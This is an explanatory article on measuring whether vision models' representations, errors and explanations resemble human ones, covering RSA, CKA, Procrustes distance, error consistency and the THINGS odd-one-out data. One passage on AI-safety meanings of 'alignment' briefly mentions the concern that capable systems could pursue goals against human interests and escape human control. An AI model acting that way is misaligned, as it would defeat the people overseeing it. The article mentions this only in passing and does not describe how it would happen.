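# Comparing vision models with people: internal representations and error patterns as measures of alignment

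## What does it mean to say that a vision model is aligned with people?

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns information about it, such as the name of the object in the picture. Almost all current vision models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Researchers who compare these models with human vision call a model aligned with people when it handles images much as people do. This can mean that its internal activity is structured like human perception, that it makes the mistakes people make, or that its decisions depend on the parts of a picture people would point to. Psychologists and neuroscientists make such comparisons because a network that resembles human vision could serve as a scientific model of it. Engineers make them because they can learn little from a model's accuracy about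 how it arrives at its answers.

### Classifiers, layers and representations

The easiest vision model to compare with a person is an image classifier. It takes a photograph, represented by the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and outputs one label from a fixed list. The list may hold sixteen everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and chair, or the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection that researchers commonly use to train and test classifiers. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

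A vision model turns pixels into a label through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. Each number in the list is an activation, and the whole list that one image produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the image. *Foundations of Computer Vision* (Torralba, Isola and Freeman, 2024) describes each layer of activations as a different representation of the data, so a network with fifty layers has fifty representations of the same photograph. The last layer holds one number per category. A final step turns these numbers into confidences that add up to one, and the category with the highest confidence becomes the label.

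Training gradually adjusts a model's weights so that it assigns higher confidence to the correct labels of the training images. This procedure doesn't specify what the intermediate layers should represent, so whether they resemble human internal representations has to be measured.

Most comparisons involve three kinds of model. A convolutional network consists largely of small filters. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image to detect a local pattern, such as an edge. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's numbers using a weighted mixture of the numbers for all the other patches, so distant parts of the image can influence one another from the first layer. A vision-language model is trained on images paired with text. In CLIP, a well-known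 example, training makes the representation of an image more similar to that of its caption and less similar to those of other captions.

These kinds overlap, since the part of a vision-language model that processes images can be a convolutional network or a transformer. Chat systems that accept pictures, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are vision-language models that answer in words. Their makers keep the internals private, so outside researchers can usually study only the answers.

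### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose two classifiers each label 100 photographs, ten of which show bears. Both get every bear wrong and the other ninety photographs right, so both are 90% accurate. The first labels the bears as cats and the second labels them as books. The bear example comes from Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), who ask in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* which of two such systems is more reliable and whose mistakes people would more readily accept. Cats, like bears, are furry animals with four legs, so the first classifier has presumably learned something about fur or animal shape. It is hard to find a similar explanation for labeling a bear as a book. A third classifier could also reach 90% by labeling all the bears correctly and getting ten photographs of chairs wrong. Errors therefore provide two kinds of information that accuracy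 does not: which images a system gets wrong, and which wrong labels it gives them.

Identical answers would not prove identical processing. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, draw an analogy with sorting. Bubblesort swaps neighboring items until none are out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen value and sorts the parts, yet both produce the same sorted list. If two systems respond differently to the same image, however, they must differ internally, either in the representation or in the step that turns it into a response.

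In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) trained three copies of one network on the same celebrity portraits to tell whether a person was smiling. All three reached 92–93% accuracy. For each portrait, they then estimated which point in the image had mattered most to the decision. In the first network, that point was on the mouth in 84% of portraits. In the second, it was on the mouth in about 0.2% and on the nose in 54%. In the third, it was on the mouth in 39% and on the nose in 30%. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods behind such estimates can mislead, but a gap between 84% and 0.2% is hard to attribute to noise.

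### Three places to make the comparison

Bang and colleagues divide earlier work into studies that compared a model's internal representations with human cognitive processes and studies that compared its output decisions with human errors. Their own measure, explanation alignment, adds a third kind of comparison, which they call "complementary" to the other two.

Representational alignment is how closely a network's internal representations match people's in structure. To measure it, researchers show the same images to a network and to people and compare which images each represents as similar. If people find a wolf and a husky alike and a teapot quite different from both, an aligned network's representations of the three photographs should show the same pattern. Nobody can read a person's representations directly, so researchers either record brain activity while people view the images or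 collect similarity judgments, for instance by asking which of three pictures is the odd one out. Brain recordings in particular are expensive and hard to collect, as Xu and colleagues point out.

Behavioral alignment concerns whether a model and a person give the same responses, including the same wrong ones, to the same images. Measuring it requires only a record of answers, so it is easy to do and works on closed systems. Its limitation is the one-way inference described above. Explanation alignment compares a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a decision, with the region of the image that people mark as relevant.

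These kinds of alignment overlap more than their names suggest. Picking the odd one out is behavior, yet researchers routinely compare a person's choice with distances between representations inside a network. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that behavioral alignment can even count as a special case of representational alignment, because every response comes from some representation plus a step that maps it to an output. Xu and colleagues draw the line just before the final label and count a classifier's confidences as internal. The same measurement may therefore be labeled differently in two papers, so it is safer to go by what the researchers recorded from the model, whether activations, answers, or the importance of pixels.

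Some recent work measures the alignment of the same networks in more than one way. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of six vision models, uses both human similarity judgments and the overlap between the image regions that drive a model and those that people attend to. The stated reason for using both is that different measures capture different properties of human perception.

### Two senses of "alignment"

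In AI safety, "alignment" usually means something else. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, note that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word needs to specify what is to be aligned and with what. They find three main answers in the literature. The first concerns whether systems reliably do what their developers want. The second concerns whether deployed systems create or worsen harmful social trends. The third concerns the danger that very capable future systems will pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control.

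None of the three requires a system to process anything the way people do. In comparisons of vision models with people, by contrast, alignment means that a model's representations, errors or explanations match their human counterparts, whether those are good or bad.

A model can be perfectly aligned in one sense without being aligned in the other. In the first sense that Jha and colleagues describe, any shortfall from the most competent possible output counts as misalignment, so a classifier that never made a mistake would be perfectly aligned. Error consistency, a standard behavioral measure, measures how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. The same classifier would score zero on it, because it would have no errors to share with people. A classifier that reproduced every human mistake would score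 high on error consistency but would be misaligned in the first sense.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses "behavioral" and "representational" alignment differently, as names for two families of AI safety methods. Behavioral methods work with a model's inputs and outputs, while representational methods work with its internal activations and need not involve any human representation.

Some researchers hope to connect these senses of alignment. Xu and colleagues begin from human values and argue that models whose errors resemble human errors are inherently more trustworthy. This empirical hypothesis needs evidence beyond the similarity scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat aligning a model with human values as a separate goal, which they call "notoriously difficult to define and measure". They raise only the possibility that human-like representations might help with it.

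### Difficult images and the human–human baseline

Clear photographs are poor material for comparing mistakes because people and good classifiers make so few on them. If two observers are each right on 95% of images and their errors are independent, both will be right on about 90.25% of the images (0.95 × 0.95) and both wrong on about 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). They will therefore be both right or both wrong on about 90.5% of the images by chance.

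Researchers therefore often use out-of-distribution images, which differ from those a model was trained on. Examples include blurred or noisy photographs, pictures in the style of a painting, and black silhouettes. These images cause more errors, and the errors are more informative. Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the training set. A silhouette is out of distribution for a network trained only on photographs, but perhaps ordinary for one trained on images from all over the web.

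People also disagree with one another on such images, so a model's score should be compared with how well people agree among themselves. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, took published responses from ten people who had sorted silhouettes into sixteen categories, and computed error consistency for each of the 45 possible pairs of people. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average across pairs, called the human–human baseline, was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model that scores 0.45 on these silhouettes therefore agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other, even though its score is less than half the maximum.

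Athreya and Malladi then scored 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 reached the human–human baseline. The median score of the other 30 was 78% of that baseline. The baseline is rough because it comes from only ten observers and 80 images, so the exact count of four deserves less weight than the size of the gap between 4 and 34.

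The human baseline also depends on the images and the measure. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports a human baseline of about 0.39 for error consistency on a widely used set of distorted images. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine cognition, scores how closely a model's answers track the typical human answer. On its image tasks, the human baseline is 0.95, a random baseline gets 0.05, and Claude Opus 4.7 gets 0.45. A score therefore means very little without its human baseline, since 0.45 would be just under the human level on the silhouettes, above it on the distorted images, and less than half of it in *CogGym*.

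Many papers call the baseline a "noise ceiling". *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, estimates a lower and an upper bound for it, because variation between people limits how well any model can match them. "Ceiling" is slightly misleading when the figure is an average over pairs of people, since a model can score above that average, as some pairs do. The highest model scores in the silhouette study ran from 0.54 to 0.59, above the average of 0.489 for pairs of people, but Athreya and Malladi do not read them as superhuman. They compared each observer with the average of the other nine, and the most typical person reached 0.616, so the best models behave like fairly typical members of the panel. The observers averaged 0.487 in this comparison, practically the same as for pairs, so models did not get an easier target by being scored against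 a group average instead of one possibly erratic person.

A baseline is just as necessary when the comparison concerns image regions. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers to attend to the places where people look, computes how well individual viewers' gaze maps correlate with one another for each image. Nearly everyone looks at the same spot in some images, but when viewers look at different places, there is no single human pattern for a model to match.

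## How can a network's internal representation be compared with a person's?

One layer of a vision model might represent a photograph of a dog as a list of 2,048 numbers. A brain scan of someone looking at the same photograph might yield activity levels at several thousand points, and a psychologist might describe what the person perceives with features such as "furry" or "animal". The lists can't sensibly be correlated directly, because the 300th number in the network's list has no counterpart in the scan or among the features. Even two copies of one network have this problem if they were trained from different random starting weights. A pattern that raises the 300th number in one copy may raise the 12th in the other, or raise fifty numbers slightly. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that researchers also can't specify in advance what the two systems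 being compared should agree about, because nobody knows what most of these numbers encode.

Researchers avoid this problem by comparing relations among images, such as how close images of a dog and a cat are in each system. The idea comes from psychology. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace it to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work on "second-order isomorphism", a resemblance between two sets of relations among the same objects.

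### Representational similarity analysis

In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini turned this idea into a standard procedure, usually called RSA. They faced the same mismatch between different kinds of brain recording, between individuals and between species.

The researcher shows both systems the same set of images and, for each system, computes how dissimilar its responses to each pair of images are. These dissimilarities fill a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which has a row and a column for each image. The table is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so *n* images give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct values. The researcher lists these values in the same order for both systems and correlates the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the lists agree perfectly, and one near 0 means that a pair's dissimilarity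 in one system does not predict its dissimilarity in the other.

Researchers using RSA must choose how to measure dissimilarity within each system and how to correlate the two tables. A common measure of dissimilarity is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers treated as points in space. Another is correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It ignores the overall strength of the responses and depends only on their pattern. To correlate the tables, most researchers use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. Human ratings and network distances have no common unit, so it is safer to compare their order than their size. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) uses correlation distance within each system and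 Spearman's correlation between the tables.

An invented example shows how the calculation works and what its result can obscure. Suppose people and a model each give dissimilarities for pairs of photographs of a dog, a cat, a car and a lorry. Rank 1 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | .20 | 2 | .30 | 2 |
| car–lorry | .10 | 1 | .20 | 1 |
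| dog–car | .90 | 5 | .60 | 3 |
| dog–lorry | .95 | 6 | .70 | 4 |
| cat–car | .85 | 4 | .80 | 6 |
| cat–lorry | .80 | 3 | .75 | 5 |

The ranks match for the first two pairs and differ by two for each of the other four, so the squared differences sum to 16. With six pairs, Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 16)/(6 × 35), or about .54. Many readers would interpret that as moderate agreement.

Over the four pairs that combine an animal with a vehicle, however, the correlation is −.60. People judge the dog to be less like the vehicles than the cat is, while the model places the dog closer to them. The overall correlation is positive only because people and the model both place the two animals close together, the two vehicles close together, and the animals far from the vehicles. A model could therefore reach .54 while getting the finer relations mostly backwards.

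Pearson's correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, is .94 for the same six pairs and −.53 for the four. It is higher overall because it reflects the full size of the wide gap between the small and large dissimilarities. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which correlation the researchers used and whether their images fall into a few obvious groups. If the images do, it helps to recompute the score using only pairs of the same type.

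The choice of items to compare can change the result more than the effect under study does. Khaous and Wisniewski showed this with speech, where the acoustic relations among vowels provide a reference that does not depend on any model. Across fifteen languages, speech models matched this reference better than simple acoustic features did, by 0.0545 in RSA score. Swapping some vowel categories for others, while keeping their number the same, changed that gap by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories had no measurable effect. These figures cannot be assumed to hold for photographs, but the four-image example has the same weakness, because replacing the lorry with a horse would change three of the six pairs.

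### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use another index, centered kernel alignment or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of one system's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the corresponding table for the other system. The rows must refer to the same images in the same order, but the number of columns can differ. The researcher first centers both tables by subtracting from each column its average over the images. Linear CKA, the usual version, is then

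CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a table.

YᵀX has one entry for each pair of units, one from each system. An entry is large and positive when the two units rise and fall together across the images, and large and negative when one rises as the other falls. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries. The denominator corrects for how large and how interrelated the activations are within each system, so CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the two tables are identical. If each system had a single unit, CKA would be the squared correlation between those two units.

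This numerator compares units with units, but it avoids the correspondence problem because it sums over every pairing, so no unit needs a designated partner. The same numerator can also be computed by comparing images. XXᵀ is a table of similarities between every pair of images in one system, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the other. Multiplying the matching cells of these two tables and adding up the products gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖². Linear CKA is therefore closely related to RSA, but it uses similarities instead of dissimilarities, and their actual sizes instead of their ranks.

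To check that the index works, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random starting weights. A layer in one network should resemble the layer at the same depth in another network more than it resembles any other layer. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time. The rate was 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's. It was at most 15.1% for several versions of canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of units that correlate as strongly as possible across two networks. Every index passed the test on transformers, so the older methods' failure depends on the kind of network.

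The test is convincing because it has a known right answer. In a comparison with people, though, no one can say beforehand which layer, if any, should match human judgments of similarity.

CKA works well for comparing networks, but like RSA, it measures human alignment only when one of the two tables comes from human data. Two networks can have a CKA of .95 with each other and both be quite unlike a person. Bang and colleagues, whose division of the field the previous section described, cite three papers for the match between representations and human cognition, but all three compare networks with other networks. One is the paper by Kornblith and colleagues. The other two are Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021), which compares networks of different widths and depths, and Raghu and colleagues (2021), which compares vision transformers with convolutional networks.

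### Procrustes distance

A third approach lines the two representations up and measures what is left over. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and all the images together form a cloud of points. The researcher rotates one cloud, and if necessary reflects it, until it lies as close as possible to the other. The remaining mismatch is the Procrustes distance:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

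A distance of zero means that one cloud fits exactly onto the other. Lower values mean greater similarity, whereas in RSA and CKA higher values do.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, explains that the Procrustes distance has the mathematical properties of a true distance. For example, the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If a model is close to one person and that person is close to another, this limits how far the model can be from the second person. RSA and CKA scores don't guarantee this, so they are a weaker basis for sorting many systems into groups.

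The Procrustes distance is harder to use for comparisons with people because it needs coordinates for each image from both the network and the person. Human judgments come as ratings, choices or distances, which researchers must first convert into coordinates. RSA can use a table of human dissimilarities directly, which is probably one reason it is so common in this work.

### Which differences should count?

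Each of these measures is invariant to certain changes to a representation, which means the changes don't affect its score. The table below, which follows Klabunde and colleagues, lists the main cases. The RSA column assumes Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation.

| Change to one representation | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the units in a different order | same score | same score | same score | same score |
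| Rotating the cloud of points | same score | same score | same score | same score |
| Multiplying every activation by one positive number | same score | same score | changes, unless both clouds first get the same overall size | same score |
| Adding a constant to a unit's activations | same score | same score | changes, unless both tables are centered | same score |
| Stretching some directions more than others | changes | changes | changes | same score |

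Few dispute that a measure should ignore the order of a network's units, which is arbitrary. The case for ignoring rotation is less obvious, because a rotation mixes the units, making each new unit a weighted sum of the old ones. But a rotation preserves every distance between images. Kornblith and colleagues add that training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a representation, at least for networks that start from the usual kinds of random weights, so a measure that penalized rotation would penalize a chance result of the starting weights.

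Klabunde and colleagues note, however, that rotation matters when the axes have meanings of their own, such as a scale from dark to bright, because those meanings are lost. This can apply to human representations, since researchers often describe objects along dimensions with readable meanings. Even a perfect score on a rotation-invariant measure would not show that any unit in the network stands for "bright".

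The measures differ most in how they treat stretching. Suppose a network has two units. The first is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and the second is +1 for the larger member of each category and −1 for the smaller. The dog is then at (1, 1), the cat at (1, −1), the lorry at (−1, 1) and the car at (−1, −1), so the dog is as far from the cat as from the lorry. A second network is identical except that its first unit is ten times as strong, so the dog is ten times as far from the lorry as from the cat. Canonical correlation gives the two networks a perfect score of 1, while linear CKA gives them .71. If both sets of points are first scaled to the same overall size, the Procrustes distance between them is .67, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41.

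Canonical correlation is arguably right to ignore the stretch. The next layer of the first network could multiply the first unit by ten and behave exactly as the second network does, so both contain the same information in an equally usable form. Kornblith and colleagues accept that the stretch can be undone but give two reasons not to ignore it. The directions in which activations vary most tend to be the same in networks trained from different starting weights, which suggests that the amount of variation is meaningful. Training also depends on the scale of a layer's inputs, and networks usually learn first from the directions with the most variation.

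They also prove that any measure invariant to every such stretch gives every representation the same score when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. This holds provided that no image's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others'. With 100 images and 1,000 units, stretching and mixing the units can turn any such arrangement of the images into any other. Human comparisons often fall into this range because layers with thousands of units are common and collecting human judgments for thousands of images is expensive.

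The reason to count stretching is more direct when a model is compared with human similarity judgments, because stretching can change which objects are closer together in the model's representation. In the example, it changes whether a dog is closer to a cat than to a lorry. Regression from model features to brain responses, a popular alternative in neuroscience, largely removes this kind of difference because it fits a new weight for every feature.

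RSA scores also depend on the choice of distance. A rotation of the units can change the score under correlation distance but not under Euclidean distance, so two papers that both report "RSA" may use different criteria for which representations count as the same. A positive score on any of these measures doesn't necessarily mean a real resemblance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that raw scores for unrelated representations can be well above zero when layers are wide and images are few.

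### Collecting the human side

Researchers can fill in the human table from brain recordings or from judgments. In the simplest kind of judgment, a participant rates how different two images are on a scale. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, compare this method with several others. The main problem with rating is the number of pairs, since 10 images need 45 ratings, 50 need 1,225, and 100 need 4,950. Participants also cannot see their earlier ratings, so they may use the scale differently as a long session goes on.

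Sorting images into piles is much faster, because people place each image only once. But one person's piles show only whether two images belong together. A wolf and a husky in the same pile count as identical, while a fox and a teapot outside that pile count as equally different from the wolf.

In an arrangement task, participants drag pictures around a computer screen so that similar ones are close together. Each movement changes a picture's distance from all the others, so it conveys many judgments at once. But because the screen is flat, participants can't place four pictures at equal distances from one another, even if they find all four equally different.

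Kriegeskorte and Mur solve this by having each participant make several arrangements. The first contains all the images, and later ones contain subsets that an algorithm chooses to improve the weakest estimates. For instance, if all the faces were crammed into one corner, a small slip of the mouse could matter more than the real differences among them, so the participant next spreads only the faces over the whole screen. Distances on different screens have different scales, so the method uses only the ratios between distances within each screen when it combines them into one RDM.

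*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* uses human data from this task. Sixteen people judged 92 pictures of people, animals, and natural and artificial objects, and averaging their tables gave one RDM with 4,186 distinct values. Four large clusters stand out in it. Coarse structure of this kind largely determined the score in the four-image example.

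All these methods assume that human similarity behaves like distance, which is not always true. Kriegeskorte and Mur note that a cat and a dog may seem more alike when a bird is added to the set, and that people may judge Korea to be more similar to China than China is to Korea. An RDM has a single value for each pair, so it cannot record this asymmetry, and it either averages over contexts or fixes one context for all pairs.

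### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a participant picks the odd one out of three images, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair without having to interpret a rating scale. The third image provides context that determines which properties matter. For example, a dog and a cat clearly belong together when the third image is a candelabra, but the choice is harder when it is a wolf. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people put them together, across many different third images.

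The largest collection of such choices uses photographs from THINGS (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019), a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 object concepts. The team sampled these concepts systematically from American English nouns for concrete, picturable things. This breadth makes the result less likely to depend on a few favorite categories. Researchers used one photograph of each concept for the odd-one-out task.

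With 1,854 images, there are about 1.06 billion possible triplets. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices collected online from 12,340 people, enough for fewer than one triplet in two hundred. To fill the gaps, the researchers used a statistical model that describes each object with numbers on 66 dimensions, fitted to predict people's choices. Many of these dimensions have a recognizable meaning, such as "colorful" or "animal-related".

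*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same test to a network. It computes the cosine similarity between each pair of the network's representations of the three images, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The two images with the highest similarity are grouped together, and the third is the network's odd one out. If the similarities were .7 for dog and cat, .2 for dog and candelabra and .1 for cat and candelabra, the odd one out would be the candelabra. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which the network's odd one out matches the human choice.

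Guessing gives an accuracy of one third. The upper limit is well below 100% because people disagree. If 15 of 25 people pick the knife from a triplet and ten pick the table, a model that gives one answer can match at most 15 of them. Researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and used them to estimate a maximum accuracy of 67.22%. A model with 50% accuracy is therefore about halfway between guessing and the maximum.

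Much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the answers matched 86.34% of the time. This is probably somewhat high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and participants may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap between 86% and 67% suggests that a model could fit one individual considerably better than it can fit the crowd, which is the comparison most published scores use.

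Odd-one-out accuracy can miss disagreements between people and a model, as the four-image example shows. The dog, cat, car and lorry form four triplets, each containing either both animals or both vehicles. People and the model agree on all four, so accuracy is 100%, even though their dissimilarities for the animal–vehicle pairs correlate at −.60. Only triplets without such an easy pair, such as three animals, can reveal finer disagreements. A very large random sample includes some of these. Hebart and colleagues found that the 4.70 million choices predicted separate similarity ratings within categories better than an earlier set of 1.46 million had, even though accuracy over all triplets hardly changed.

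Muttenthaler and colleagues also compute a second odd-one-out accuracy. They fit a linear transformation, a table of weights that stretches and mixes the network's features, to make the network's choices match human choices as closely as possible. They then test it on triplets of images that weren't used in the fitting. The first accuracy shows whether distances in the network already follow human similarity judgments, while the second shows whether the network contains the information needed to reproduce those judgments after its features are reweighted. A high second accuracy is partly due to the human data used in the fitting.

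RSA can also use the THINGS choices. Mehta and Bonner compute the human RDM from the 66 numbers for each object and correlate it with the RDM of a network layer. The human RDM therefore comes from a model of people's choices, though a good one, since the 66 numbers predict 64.13% of choices not used to fit them, against an estimated maximum of about 68%.

A network also has many layers, and reporting only the highest-scoring one would overstate the network's similarity to people. Mehta and Bonner therefore divide the object concepts into two groups, choose the best layer on one group, and report its score on the other.

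## How closely do vision models' representations match human similarity judgments?

A classifier trained only to name objects reproduces some of the structure in human similarity judgments, and much more once researchers reweight its features to fit those judgments. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) reported both findings in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, one of the first large comparisons.

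### Reweighting a classifier's features

The researchers used six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people online rated the similarity of pairs from the same set on a scale from 0 to 10, until each of the 7,140 pairs in a set had ten ratings. The researchers compared these ratings with activations from four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each pair, they took the two lists of activations from a network's last hidden layer, multiplied them number by number and added up the products. They then computed R², the share of the variation in the average human ratings that these sums explain.

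The researchers next gave each feature its own weight, so that the similarity of images *i* and *j* became

s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i) fₖ(j)

where fₖ(i) is the activation of unit *k* for image *i*, and wₖ is that unit's weight. They chose the weights that best predicted the human ratings, with a penalty on large weights. A weight can strengthen or mute a feature, but it can't create one that the network lacks. The table gives R² for VGG, which did best of the four on every set.

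| Photographs | Original features | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reweighted, tested on new photographs | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | .58 | .84 | .74 | .90 |
| Automobiles | .51 | .79 | .58 | .83 |
| Fruits | .27 | .53 | .36 | .57 |
| Furniture | .19 | .67 | .35 | .65 |
| Mixed | .37 | .72 | .54 | .70 |
| Vegetables | .27 | .52 | .35 | .62 |

The test on new pairs was probably too lenient. Each photograph belongs to 119 pairs, so both photographs in a "new" pair had nearly always appeared in other pairs used for fitting. For furniture and the mixed set, R² on this test is higher than the reliability of the human ratings. The test on new photographs is a better guide because no photograph appears in both the fitting and the test. On this second test, reweighting helps modestly with automobiles and considerably with furniture, and VGG remains well below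 the reliability of the human ratings on all six sets.

Poor grouping accounted for much of the mismatch between the original features and human judgments. Human ratings of animals formed compact clusters and a sensible family tree, but VGG's similarities formed neither until the researchers reweighted its features. On new animal photographs, the original features grouped primates with four-legged animals, while the reweighted features kept them apart.

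The weights were specific to the set they were fitted to. Weights from the fruit ratings explained only 14% of the variation in the animal ratings, compared with 58% for the original features. This makes sense if people compare fruits and animals on different properties. A single weighting fitted to all six sets did better, raising the explained variation from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also fitted weights to five sets at a time and reported R² values of .53 to .63 for the sixth. These values may be unreliable, because the .62 for furniture is hard to reconcile with the .35 they got from weights fitted to other furniture photographs.

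The researchers also tested the reweighted features on a category-learning task. They divided new photographs into two, three or four groups, using similarities from either the original or the reweighted features, and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned the groups based on the reweighted features more easily, which suggests that the weights captured more than quirks of the rating task.

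### Odd-one-out accuracy across many networks

Six sets of photographs cover little of what people can recognize. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the odd-one-out test on more than 70 networks, comparing their choices with people's for the 1,854 THINGS objects. The table shows seven of the networks. "Fitted" accuracy is measured after applying a linear transformation to a network's representations, fitted to human choices about other objects. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the estimated maximum is 67.2%.

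| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out, original | Odd-one-out, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 (cosine softmax) | ImageNet labels | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | ImageNet without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50 (Barlow Twins) | ImageNet without labels | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
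| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million images with text | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion labeled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Across all the networks, accuracy on ImageNet correlated only weakly with agreement with people (about .10 before fitting and .22 after). AlexNet, an early classifier that is very inaccurate by today's standards, had a higher fitted score than EfficientNet-B7 (52.4%), which labels 84.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

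Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the triplet task itself is poorly suited to networks. They built triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labeled photographs, with two images from one broad class and the third from another. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of .70 with success on these triplets, so better classifiers tend to be better at picking the odd one out when category labels define the answer. Human choices must also depend on relations other than these categories.

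The training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, clearly affected odd-one-out accuracy. Several networks with the same ResNet-50 design learned from the same photographs and reached 77–78% accuracy on ImageNet, but their original odd-one-out accuracy ranged from 45.8% to 52.8%. The lowest score came from label smoothing, which trains a network toward slightly less than full confidence, and the highest from an objective based on the angles between representations. Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR did better than Barlow Twins. Both methods bring together the representations of two altered copies of a photograph, but only SimCLR also pushes the representations of different photographs apart.

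By contrast, different designs with the same objective scored about the same, and the number of adjustable weights had no visible effect.

After fitting, training data mattered most. Networks trained on images with text, along with ViT-G/14, reached about 60–61.5%, while the best network trained on ImageNet alone reached 56.7%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and the estimated maximum is 100%, these scores are roughly 80% and 69%. Text can't fully explain the difference, since ViT-G/14 learned from labels, though it had about 30,000 of them. The number of images doesn't seem to explain it either, since image–text collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images gave similar results. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that larger collections alone will close the remaining gap.

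Whether CLIP outperforms AlexNet depends on whether a paper reports accuracy before or after fitting. CLIP's original distances agree with human judgments less often than AlexNet's do, but after fitting, CLIP is ahead by nearly seven points. CLIP's features contain the information that people use, but the distances between its representations weight that information incorrectly.

The transformation also transferred better than Peterson and colleagues' weights had. Although it was fitted only to THINGS choices, it raised the networks' RSA scores on two other image collections, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen. It probably transferred better because THINGS covers far more kinds of objects than a set of fruits or chairs.

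### Learning dimensions from choices

Odd-one-out accuracy summarizes the results for all these objects in one number. To find out which properties people and networks share, researchers use sparse embeddings, in which most of an object's values are zero. The 66 THINGS dimensions come from one such embedding. An algorithm learns the dimensions from the triplet choices, and nobody names them in advance.

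The algorithm starts by giving every object random values on, say, 150 dimensions. To get the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their values dimension by dimension and adds up the products. It then predicts how often people will pair objects *i* and *j* when the third object is *k*:

P(i and j together) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

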